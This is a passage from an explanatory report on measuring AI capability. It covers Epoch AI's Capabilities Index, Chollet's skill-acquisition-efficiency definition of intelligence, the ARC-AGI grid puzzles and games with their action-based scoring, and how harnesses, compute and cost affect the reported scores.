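Ho and colleagues used 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models provide too few links. With so many links, one bad score distorts the estimates less than in the example above.

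### What an ECI value means

The formula determines only the relative sizes of the gaps between models. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and every other score follows from the data. The scores resemble IQs, but they are not based on a norm group, and Epoch warns that an absolute score is meaningless on its own. Because the scale has no maximum, it cannot show how far a system is from AGI, which is the main purpose of the ten-domain score.

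Differences between scores are meaningful. In Epoch AI's data, the first version of GPT-4 scores 126, GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162, so the gain from GPT-5 to Fable 5 is half as large as the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The 90% range for Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, which includes the scores of several rivals. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models could complete in tests by the evaluation group METR.

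Epoch AI also uses the index to estimate the speed of progress. By its estimate, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Such estimates depend on the spacing of the scale as well as the order of the models, and the spacing is much less robust. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, fitted a similar model to 4,605 benchmark scores to adjust AI prices for quality. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination left the ranking of the models almost unchanged, with an agreement of 0.998, but moved the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year. The headline estimate was a fall of 0.73 log points, or about 52%, a year. The ECI's rankings are therefore probably more reliable than its growth rates.

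### One number for many abilities

The ECI assumes that a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that, for benchmarks with more than 40 results, the fitted capabilities account for about 81% of the variation in scores. The errors follow a pattern, however. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data and found that a second factor, which he called "Claudiness", explained much of the remaining variation. Models high in Claudiness are strong at programming but weak at vision and mathematics.

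For some buyers, this second factor matters more than the total. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch also calculates the index for individual fields, using only the benchmarks in each. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A software company that chose by the total would have picked the model that scored lower in software engineering.

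The index also covers abilities unevenly. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without changing the questions. This happens because the method uses a benchmark's average score and ignores the individual answers, which many developers do not publish. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, audits benchmarks question by question to find out which abilities they actually measure. Question-level data would remove the splitting problem, but a set of benchmarks with hundreds of mathematics questions and no music questions would still produce a score for mathematics.

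Epoch has since replaced the original curve-fitting with a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for each quantity. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says that the new version has better-justified margins of error and allows direct comparisons between models. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) objects that its results depend on how Epoch treats perfect scores. Any method based on these curves has to handle perfect scores somehow, because the curve never reaches 100% and a perfect score would imply infinite capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, treating a perfect score as 99% places the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while treating it as 99.9% places it 6.9 units above. The problem grows as models improve, because more of them get perfect scores.

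Changing the benchmarks can also change how the top models rank. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for first place on the ECI, but Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Fable 5.2 clearly first and Astra second on its own composite. Hong (2026) tested both models on Epoch's own tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

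## Measuring how efficiently a system learns new tasks

Domain scores and capability indices measure what a system can do, but not how much practice it needed. Two programs that play a card game equally well get the same score, even if one learned the game in an evening and the other played a hundred million hands. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, argues that a test of intelligence must account for that difference.

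### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argues that developers can give a program skill at any task they know in advance, either by writing their own knowledge of the task into it or by giving it more training data. To show how little intelligence the second method needs, he describes a program that stores situations in a table, each with the right move beside it. For each new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and copies its move. A video game can supply endless training data, so with a big enough table this program could play any video game well, but if the designers changed the rules, most of the table would be useless.

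Skill is better evidence of efficient learning in people than in AI systems. People aren't born knowing chess and don't have time to play a hundred million games, so a strong human player must have learned efficiently. The AI pioneer Allen Newell expected a chess program to need the same abilities, including planning and several kinds of learning, but Deep Blue won without most of them.

Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when performing the task is the only goal. A hospital that wants software to find fractures on X-rays has no reason to care how many X-rays the developers used to train it. But the software's accuracy is very weak evidence of how quickly it could learn to read a different kind of scan.

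### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Leaving out some weights, a system's score on one task is:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

*Priors* are the relevant knowledge the system has before it starts learning the task. *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the test goes beyond what the system could have worked out from its training. The overall score is the average across tasks.

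To define these quantities, Chollet uses Kolmogorov complexity, the program-length measure behind Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. Let *S* be the shortest program that does the task to the required standard, and *K*(*S*) its length in bits. Let *K*(*S* | *X*) be the number of bits needed to produce *S* from *X*. Then:

- priors: *P* = [*K*(*S*) − *K*(*S* | untrained system)] ÷ *K*(*S*)
- experience: *E* = the sum, over all training steps, of [*K*(*S* | system so far) − *K*(*S* | system so far and the step's data)] ÷ *K*(*S*)
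- generalisation difficulty: *GD* = *K*(*S* | untrained system and *R*) ÷ *K*(*S*), where *R* is the shortest program that gets everything right in training

Experience includes only information that is new to the system. If a fast learner absorbs everything useful in the first 10 steps of a 100-step course, only those 10 count as experience, while all 100 count for a slow learner that needs the whole course.

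Chollet illustrates the third definition with a small example. A program learns from two training points, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero", but this rule fails on the test point −0.1, whose label is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one would have been right. A task has no generalisation difficulty if the shortest rule that worked in training also works in the test.

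With the weights included, the formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of { *ω* × *θ* × Σ [*p*(*C*) × *GD* ÷ (*P* + *E*)] }

Here *θ* is the required skill level, *ω* is the value the tester places on reaching it, *C* is a possible course of training, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum covers only the courses that bring the system to the required level, so failures lower the score.

Suppose that two systems always reach the required level on a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long:

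| Invented result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the solution the system starts with | 100 bits | 700 bits |
| Relevant new information in training | 300 bits | 200 bits |
| Part that training and the starting system leave out | 600 bits | 100 bits |
| *GD* ÷ (*P* + *E*) | 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 | 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.11 |

A's score is more than thirteen times B's, although both end up equally good at the task. A system that started with the whole solution would score zero.

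The formula can also give extreme results when priors and experience are close to zero. If they total 0.01 and the generalisation difficulty is 0.99, the ratio is 99. A system with these values that succeeded by luck once in a hundred attempts would still score about 1, far more than B, which succeeds every time.

Nobody can calculate *P*, *E* or *GD*, because *K* can't be computed. Even a rough estimate of *P* for a large language model would require knowing how much of a solution the model had already learned from its training data. By running a system many times, testers can estimate how often it reaches the required skill. They have to choose the tasks and the values *ω* themselves.

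Chollet limits the tasks to ones that matter to people and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at a universal scale because human intelligence is itself specialised. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule when asked to find the longest route. Chollet presents the definition as useful, not as the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it.

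### ARC-AGI-1

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, tries to hold priors and experience roughly constant instead of calculating them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Here is a simplified version of one of Chollet's puzzles, in which R is a red cell, B is a blue cell and a dot is an empty one:

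| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R · · · B · | · · · R B · |
| Example 2 | · B · · R R | · B R R · · |
| Example 3 | B · · R · · · | B R · · · · · |
| Test | R R R · · · · B | ? |

The red object moves towards the blue one until they touch, so the answer is · · · · R R R B. The rule "move red three cells to the right" also fits the first example, but not the second. Real puzzles use two-dimensional grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver has to choose the size of the output grid and get every cell right, and Chollet allowed three attempts.

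To control priors, Chollet designed the puzzles to assume only *core knowledge*, which some developmental psychologists believe people have from birth or soon after. It includes the ideas that objects persist and affect one another by contact and that some things pursue goals, along with the ability to count small numbers of objects and tell inside from outside. The puzzles contain no words and no pictures of real things. To control experience, he gave every solver the same few examples. To make solvers generalise, he made each of the 1,000 puzzles different and kept 200 private, but he had no way to measure how much generalisation a puzzle required.

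In the first test on people, three people with high IQs between them solved every puzzle. Machines did badly for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. GPT-3 scored 0% that year and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

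These percentages count solved puzzles without adjusting for the solver's prior knowledge or training. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) lists a system, CompressARC, that works on a single puzzle at a time and solves between 20% and 34%. Under Chollet's formula, this might be a better result than o3's, because o3 had trained on the public ARC puzzles and a vast amount of other data. A system can also produce a correct grid using a rule that works only for that grid, so *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a system that solves a puzzle can use the same rule in closely related ones.

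### ARC-AGI-2

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded in 2024 with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new test kept the grids but had harder rules. A puzzle may require several rules in sequence, or contain symbols that the solver has to interpret. For example, the number of holes in a shape might determine its new colour. More than 400 people without special training tried the puzzles. They took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

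The best entry in the first year's competition, from a team at Nvidia, scored 24%. The next two scored 16.53% and 12.64%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). GPT-5.2 later reached 52.9%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* treats this as better than the human baseline, but questions why that baseline was so low. ARC Prize describes the puzzles as 100% solvable by people, meaning that some people solved each puzzle, not that a typical person would solve them all.

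### ARC-AGI-3's games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, the solver has to find the evidence instead of getting it all at the start, as in the grid puzzles. The test has 135 short games on a screen of 64 by 64 cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of the rules or the goal, and nothing moves until the player acts.

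ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists four abilities that the games test: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Suppose a game opens with a white square, two striped tiles, and a wall with a yellow ring on the far side. The player presses each key to see what it does (exploration) and finds that the square slides until it hits something, and that crossing a striped tile opens a gap in the wall (modelling). The player then guesses that the square has to reach the ring (goal-setting) and works out a route that crosses the right tile first (planning).

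Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers banned words, digits, recognisable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Beyond the tutorials, they aimed for levels that random play would solve less than once in 10,000 attempts. They also judged two games too similar if a single program could solve both in at most half the length of two separate solutions. This is a rough, practical version of the comparison in Chollet's definition of generalisation difficulty.

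### How ARC Prize tested people

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person had one attempt at each game they tried, with no instructions, and the staff asked them to stop after about 20 minutes. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize discarded sessions in which people rushed through games without really trying.

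A game qualified for ARC-AGI-3 if at least two people completed every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Across the 25 games, players finished in 145 of 342 attempts, about 42%. So the claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that some people finished each game, as with the tasks in ARC-AGI-2.

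Among the models available at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.10%.

### Scoring the number of actions

These percentages measure *relative human action efficiency*, or RHAE. An action is any move that affects the game. Reasoning and the use of tools do not count. For each level that the system completes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula:

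level score = (human baseline actions ÷ system's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The baseline is the median among the people who completed the level, or the slower of the middle two if their number is even. If the baseline is 20 actions and the system takes 40, the level score is (20 ÷ 40)² = 0.25, or 25%. On the same level, other results would score as follows:

| System's actions | Level score |
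|---|---|
| 18 or fewer | 115% |
| 20 | 100% |
| 25 | 64% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 100 | 4% |
| More than 100 | 0% |

The last row is zero because ARC Prize stops a model at five times the baseline to save money. The equation in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%. According to *VISTA* (2026), the official scoring program instead limits the squared value, which matches ARC Prize's documentation.

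Later levels count for more, with weights rising from 1 for level 1 to 5 for level 5 in a five-level game, a total of 15. If the system takes 40 actions on level 3 and matches the baseline on the others, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 4 + 5) ÷ 15 = 85%. If it earns the maximum of 115% on the other four levels, its score is 97%. The score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a system that never finishes level 5 gets at most 10 ÷ 15, or 66.7%. The final score is the average over all games.

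ARC Prize squares the ratio of human actions to system actions, so a system that needs twice as many actions as people scores 25%, not 50%. The forum user momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, objects that this guarantees high scores for people and punishes anything below human level. The objection is partly right, because a model that completed every level with five times the human number of actions would score only 4%. A score near zero therefore does not show how much of a game a model can complete.

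But the early models had more serious problems than slowness. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes replays in which models mistook a game for another from their training data. Some completed a level without learning how the game worked, and then could not build on that success in the next level.

In April 2026 ARC Prize made the scoring slightly more generous. It changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player, because one lucky choice could decide who came second, and raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. It also republished fifteen of the games. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) points out that scores from before and after April could therefore differ because of the scoring or the games rather than the system.

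### Astra's action counts

ARC Prize reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels it completed. According to R&D World, the figure comes from a run at maximum effort with OpenAI's own harness. On average, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level.

ARC Prize attributes the result to Astra's ability to turn an unfamiliar game into a compact set of symbols. Astra wrote the game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the current position and plan moves. An ARC Prize post that Marcus (2026) quotes in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* gives an example from the game s5i5. Astra's notes recorded the level, the direction a central hub pointed and the lengths of the moving parts, then listed which control performed each operation. With notes like these, a model can test a route in its reasoning before it moves.

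Action counts therefore measure how well a system uses information from the game, not how much work it does. If a person tries three routes on the screen, every move counts, but if a model works through three hundred routes in its notes and then plays the best one, only the moves in that route count. Action efficiency is still a useful measure where mistakes waste a lot of time, as in a laboratory where each experiment takes a week.

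The score is capped, so it doesn't show how far Astra is ahead. On a level with a baseline of 20 actions, a system with Astra's average saving would take about 10, but a system that took 18 would also earn the maximum score. Comparing two systems that both beat people therefore requires their action counts.

The action counts can also be misleading if a system completes only some of the levels. An agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) completed 143 of the 183 levels in the public games, using a median of 0.77 times the baseline number of actions. That median excludes the 40 levels it failed, but the overall score includes them and was only 59.4%. This makes little difference for Astra, which completed nearly all the levels.

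Marcus, who has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, felt vindicated by Astra's use of them, but said the key question was how robust the ability is. The games suit such models because their rules never change and a few symbols can describe the whole screen.

### Learning curves and limits on experience

The number of actions to complete a level is one way to measure *sample efficiency*, or how little experience a system needs to learn a task. A *learning curve* contains more information, because it plots a system's performance against the amount of experience it has had. Here are two invented systems learning the same card game:

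| Games of practice | System A's win rate | System B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | 55% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 90% |

A tester who allows only 10 practice games will prefer A, but one who measures the practice needed to win 80% of games will prefer B, because A may never reach that level. Legg and Veness saw a similar reversal when they gave MC-AIXI less practice. A single number for sample efficiency is therefore incomplete unless the tester states the amount of experience allowed or the level of skill required.

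ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* plots the level a player has reached against the total actions taken so far. A player who is learning should get through later levels without a sharp rise in actions, even though those levels are harder. A long flat stretch shows where the player got stuck, which the final score does not show.

Other tests limit how much experience a system gets. The benchmark AGI Maze sets a maximum number of steps for each target. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) gives full marks to a system that needs no more than 70% of the maximum, and beyond that applies the same squared penalty as ARC-AGI-3. With a limit of 100 steps, a system that takes 70 scores 100% and one that takes all 100 scores 49%. This method avoids the expense of testing people, but it doesn't show how a system's efficiency compares with a person's. The 70% threshold is a convenient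 choice that isn't based on human data.

A tester can also use the best possible play as the reference. *Witness* (2026), a set of puzzles in which players have to discover the rules, reports efficiency against the optimal number of actions as well as against people. Suppose that a level takes at least 8 actions, the median person takes 20 and a system takes 10. The system takes half as many actions as the person and 2 more than the minimum. Those 2 extra actions include any it used to find out how the game works and any mistakes. The optimal number doesn't depend on which people were tested, but testers shouldn't expect a first-time player to match it, because even a perfect learner has to explore.

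Chollet suggested two further methods in 2019. One is to let the solver ask for new examples of a puzzle, answer them and receive feedback. The tester counts how much feedback the solver needs before it is reliably right. The other is to train a system on one video game and measure how much practice it needs on variants that its developers have never seen. A strong human player of the battle game Dota 2, for example, can play well with a new character at the first attempt.

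### Whether training on similar puzzles counts as learning

The main objection to the ARC tests is that Chollet's own argument applies to them. Each puzzle limits the examples that a solver sees, but a developer can train the system on any number of similar puzzles beforehand. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times. Its test score would then mostly reflect this practice rather than learning during the test. In the formula, the extra training raises the system's priors and lowers the generalisation difficulty, so the system's intelligence could fall while its test score rises.

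ARC Prize accepts that this probably happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not developers intended it. Its best evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or any colours, yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the same colours ARC puzzles use for those numbers. The Nvidia team that won the 2025 competition had also trained its system on artificial puzzles.

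ARC Prize replies that it designed ARC-AGI-3 to make such practice less useful. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, and most of the private games' mechanics do not appear in the public set. The official leaderboard is meant to exclude systems that developers prepared specially for the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that all customers can use.

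ARC Prize also has evidence that narrow preparation does not transfer. A harness that researchers at Duke University had developed on three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, tr87, but left it at 0% on bp35. This is good evidence about a hand-built harness but weaker evidence about training, because a model that had practised on 10,000 varied games might do much better on new ones, and its action counts would not show that it had practised.

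Another safeguard is to compare scores on the public and private games, since training on the public ones should raise the public score more. Interpreting the gap requires knowing which set is harder, but ARC Prize's descriptions conflict. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set used for the leaderboard. Either way, the comparison will be of little use once models score nearly 100% on both sets.

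Changing the format is a stronger safeguard. These scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 and Inkling 2 Small do very well on the grid puzzles, but most of that skill did not carry over to the games, as one would expect if much of it came from practice. However, the games also require exploration, which the grid puzzles never tested, and the choice of harness lowered GPT-5.6's score. The equivalent test for GPT-6.2 and Astra would be a new format that their developers had not seen when training them.

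People also bring more than core knowledge to the games. Many adults have played video games, and all have had decades of practice with objects, obstacles and goals, so a ban on all related experience would disqualify the human baseline too. Testers can instead use a measure such as the program-length check to vary how unfamiliar the games are, and see how quickly the number of actions rises as the games become less like earlier ones. The number should rise steeply if a system relies mainly on practice, and about as slowly as it does for people if the system learns efficiently.

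## Accounting for compute, cost and test conditions

On the ARC-AGI-3 levels it completed, GPT-6 Astra made about half as many moves as the median person, but each of ARC Prize's runs cost at least $17,000. Move counts don't reflect that expense because they exclude what a model does between moves. They also depend on the test conditions, since a model will play worse if it loses its plans after every move.

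### What a tester can count

Testers usually choose among five resources:

| Resource | Usual unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations | Knowledge that programmers wrote in by hand |
| Test-time compute | Tokens | Training, and how much work each token takes |
| Money | Dollars per task | Costs that the price doesn't cover |
| Time | Minutes or hours | How many machines worked at once |
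| Energy | Kilowatt-hours | The cost of chips and staff |

A *token* is a word or part of a word, or in ARC-AGI-3 often a single cell of the screen. A run that uses fewer tokens can cost more. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, gave OpenAI's small model gpt-6-luna a series of short artificial tasks, once with the full history of each task and once with only the most recent turns. The runs with the shorter history used 10% to 16% fewer tokens but cost 2.9 to 4.0 times as much.

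The reason is that the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for input it has recently processed, as long as the prompt starts the same way. Deleting the oldest turns changes the start, so less of the input qualifies for the discount. With the full history, 94% of the input tokens were discounted, so the average price was 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.1 = 0.154 of the full rate. With the shorter history, only 48% were, and the average was 0.568.

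Measuring cost in dollars allows a comparison between AI systems and people. Human testers cost ARC Prize about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's cheapest run cost $17,332 and covered only some of the 110 private games, so it cost more than $158 per game.

ARC Prize also estimates the cost of the energy a human brain uses. At 20 watts, a 90-minute session takes 0.03 kilowatt-hours, worth about 0.6 cents. Comparing this with Astra's bill is unfair because the bill covers chips and staff as well as electricity. A fair comparison would use only the electricity Astra used, which an outside tester cannot measure.

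DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends recording response speed for every ability, because a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. The paper does not count speed among its ten faculties, since speed also depends on hardware and the network.

### Reading a plot of score against cost

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task, so the best results are near the top left. A system clearly beats another if it scores higher and costs less. If it scores higher but costs more, the choice depends on what the extra correct answers are worth. The systems that no other system clearly beats form the *Pareto frontier*, the upper left edge of the plotted points.

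In plots of score against cost, a line connects one model's results at different levels of reasoning effort, and it usually flattens as effort increases. According to *Continual-ARC* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 solved 16 of 100 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at low effort, 45 at high effort and 55 at maximum. Many such plots use a logarithmic cost axis, on which each step to the right multiplies the cost by ten, so expensive gains can look cheap. The early version of o3 gained 11.8 points on ARC-AGI-1 by using 172 times as much compute, or about 1.6 points per doubling.

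A better model can raise a system's score and lower its cost at the same time. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes an agent that scored 50.2% on ARC-AGI-3's public games with GPT-5.5 and 85.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The cost fell from $17.85 to $13.28 a game. Both figures use GPT-5.5's prices, so lower prices cannot explain the saving.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the researcher who writes as mvakde objects that the cost axis covers only computing during the test. A developer can spend any amount on training a model with similar puzzles without raising its plotted cost. Spending limits can also distort the comparison. According to a note on ARC Prize's plot, it includes only systems that cost under $10,000 to run. Taken literally, that limit would exclude every ARC-AGI-3 run of Astra.

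### Astra's scores with two harnesses

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each of two harnesses. Its Standard harness sends the model the earlier screens and the model's own visible replies, invites it to take notes, and deletes the oldest turns when the history gets too long. It does not keep the model's private reasoning. The Provider Adapter preserves that reasoning between requests and replaces old turns with a summary, a process called *compaction*. The results on the semi-private games were:

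| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Runs with more reasoning generally cost less. This is probably because ARC Prize pays for every request, and each move in the Standard harness requires a new request that includes the history. Less reasoning makes each move cheaper but may require many more moves.

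Suppose that each turn adds 4,000 tokens to the history, which can hold up to 40 turns. A player who completes a level in 15 moves sends 4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 15) = 480,000 tokens. A player who takes 100 moves sends about 12.9 million, or 27 times as many. Failure is especially expensive because ARC Prize lets a model continue until it has used five times the human number of moves. Low effort was probably cheaper than medium because the model got stuck earlier and never reached many of the later levels.

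Oddly, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort in the Standard harness. Perhaps, without private reasoning, it worked out more of the game in its visible replies, which that harness keeps. The bottom row also suggests that preserved reasoning doesn't explain the whole gap between the harnesses. With effort set to none, there was presumably little reasoning to preserve, yet the Adapter still raised the score by more than 61 points. Summarising old turns instead of deleting them probably accounts for much of that gain.

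Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra's score came from the Adapter harness and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

The same mistake is easy to make with newer models:

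| Model | Standard | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The Standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize lists Fable's 97.7% in a results table without naming the harness, so we inferred that it belongs in the Adapter column. If that is right, Claude leads with one harness and GPT-6.2 Astra with the other.

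### What the harness lets a model remember

OpenAI complained about the Standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published in July 2026, before Astra's release. It describes GPT-5.6 Sol spending a long time on each move and making little progress. Because the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the model had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that limit allows at most 42 screens, so in a long game the model also lost the record of its early experiments.

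When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%. The company benefits from a higher score, but its description of the harness matches ARC Prize's description, and both settings are available to its customers.

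OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two changes. Lencevicius measured them separately for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games, where the gap between the harnesses was 63 points. Summarising old turns while still inviting the model to take notes recovered about 54 of those points without preserving any reasoning. When the model wasn't invited to take notes, summaries recovered only 27 points, and preserving the reasoning added the other 36. Preserved reasoning therefore seems to matter much less when a model has good notes. The exact shares are uncertain because each version of the harness had only one run per game.

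The artificial tasks show why deletion can harm performance so much. In some of them, gpt-6-luna needed a fact that the harness had already deleted. It succeeded in all 200 attempts when it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 when it could not, slightly fewer than expected from guessing among the ten options. A player of ARC-AGI-3 can repeat some experiments to recover a lost rule, but each repeat uses up moves.

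Other harnesses do much more than improve memory. NVIDIA (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 in AVO, a system that can write and run code, keeps a permanent memory and has a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. Opus 5 with AVO scored 100% on the 25 public games and completed all 183 levels, compared with a baseline of about 30% for the model. AVO is not simply a puzzle solver, since NVIDIA first used it to speed up software for its chips and changed only the tools and evaluation for the games. However, the 30% baseline matches Opus 5's score on ARC Prize's leaderboard, which is based on hidden games. If NVIDIA took the baseline from there, the two scores come from different sets of games.

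NVIDIA concludes that this level of performance comes from system design as well as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the public games support that conclusion. It scored 13.3% in the Standard harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's settings and 85.1% in NVIDIA's other agent. But the model still matters a great deal, since replacing Sol with GPT-5.5 in that agent cut the score to 50.2%. A more elaborate harness is also not always better. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, which won an ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize with a deliberately simple harness, credited its gains to image input and better base models, and found that hand-made tools lowered its score.

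### Whether to score the model or the whole system

ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games through that interface. The Adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it.

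DeepMind's researchers prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Developers often do not disclose how their systems work, and outsiders may be unable to separate the parts. Even if they could, the model's score alone would not predict how the product performs in use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* adds that the human brain, too, consists of connected systems.

The paper acknowledges that if the harness is part of the system, a better harness makes the system more intelligent. This is awkward because it is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The paper's partial solution is to give people in the baseline study the same tools as the AI.

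Neither of ARC Prize's harnesses fully matches the conditions of its human test. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their recent thoughts. The Standard harness does not let the model do this, so the Adapter harness is closer to the human test on this point. A third setup, PRO-LONG, is further from it. Astra wrote its own maze solvers and programs to predict enemy patrols in that setup, and ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

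DeepMind's position is better for claims about AGI, because people will use the complete system. But a tester checking whether a new model is better than the old one has to keep the harness fixed, and even then the result may depend on the harness chosen. A model trained to rely on private reasoning loses more in the Standard harness than one that puts its thoughts in visible replies. Testing each model in both harnesses is expensive but avoids having to choose between them.

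### Tests with a fixed budget

Another way to control for cost is to give every system the same limited computer, as the ARC Prize competitions on Kaggle do. Entries run without internet access, so they cannot call the largest commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives the limits as four L4 graphics processors for 12 hours on ARC-AGI-2 and one RTX PRO 6000 for nine hours on ARC-AGI-3.

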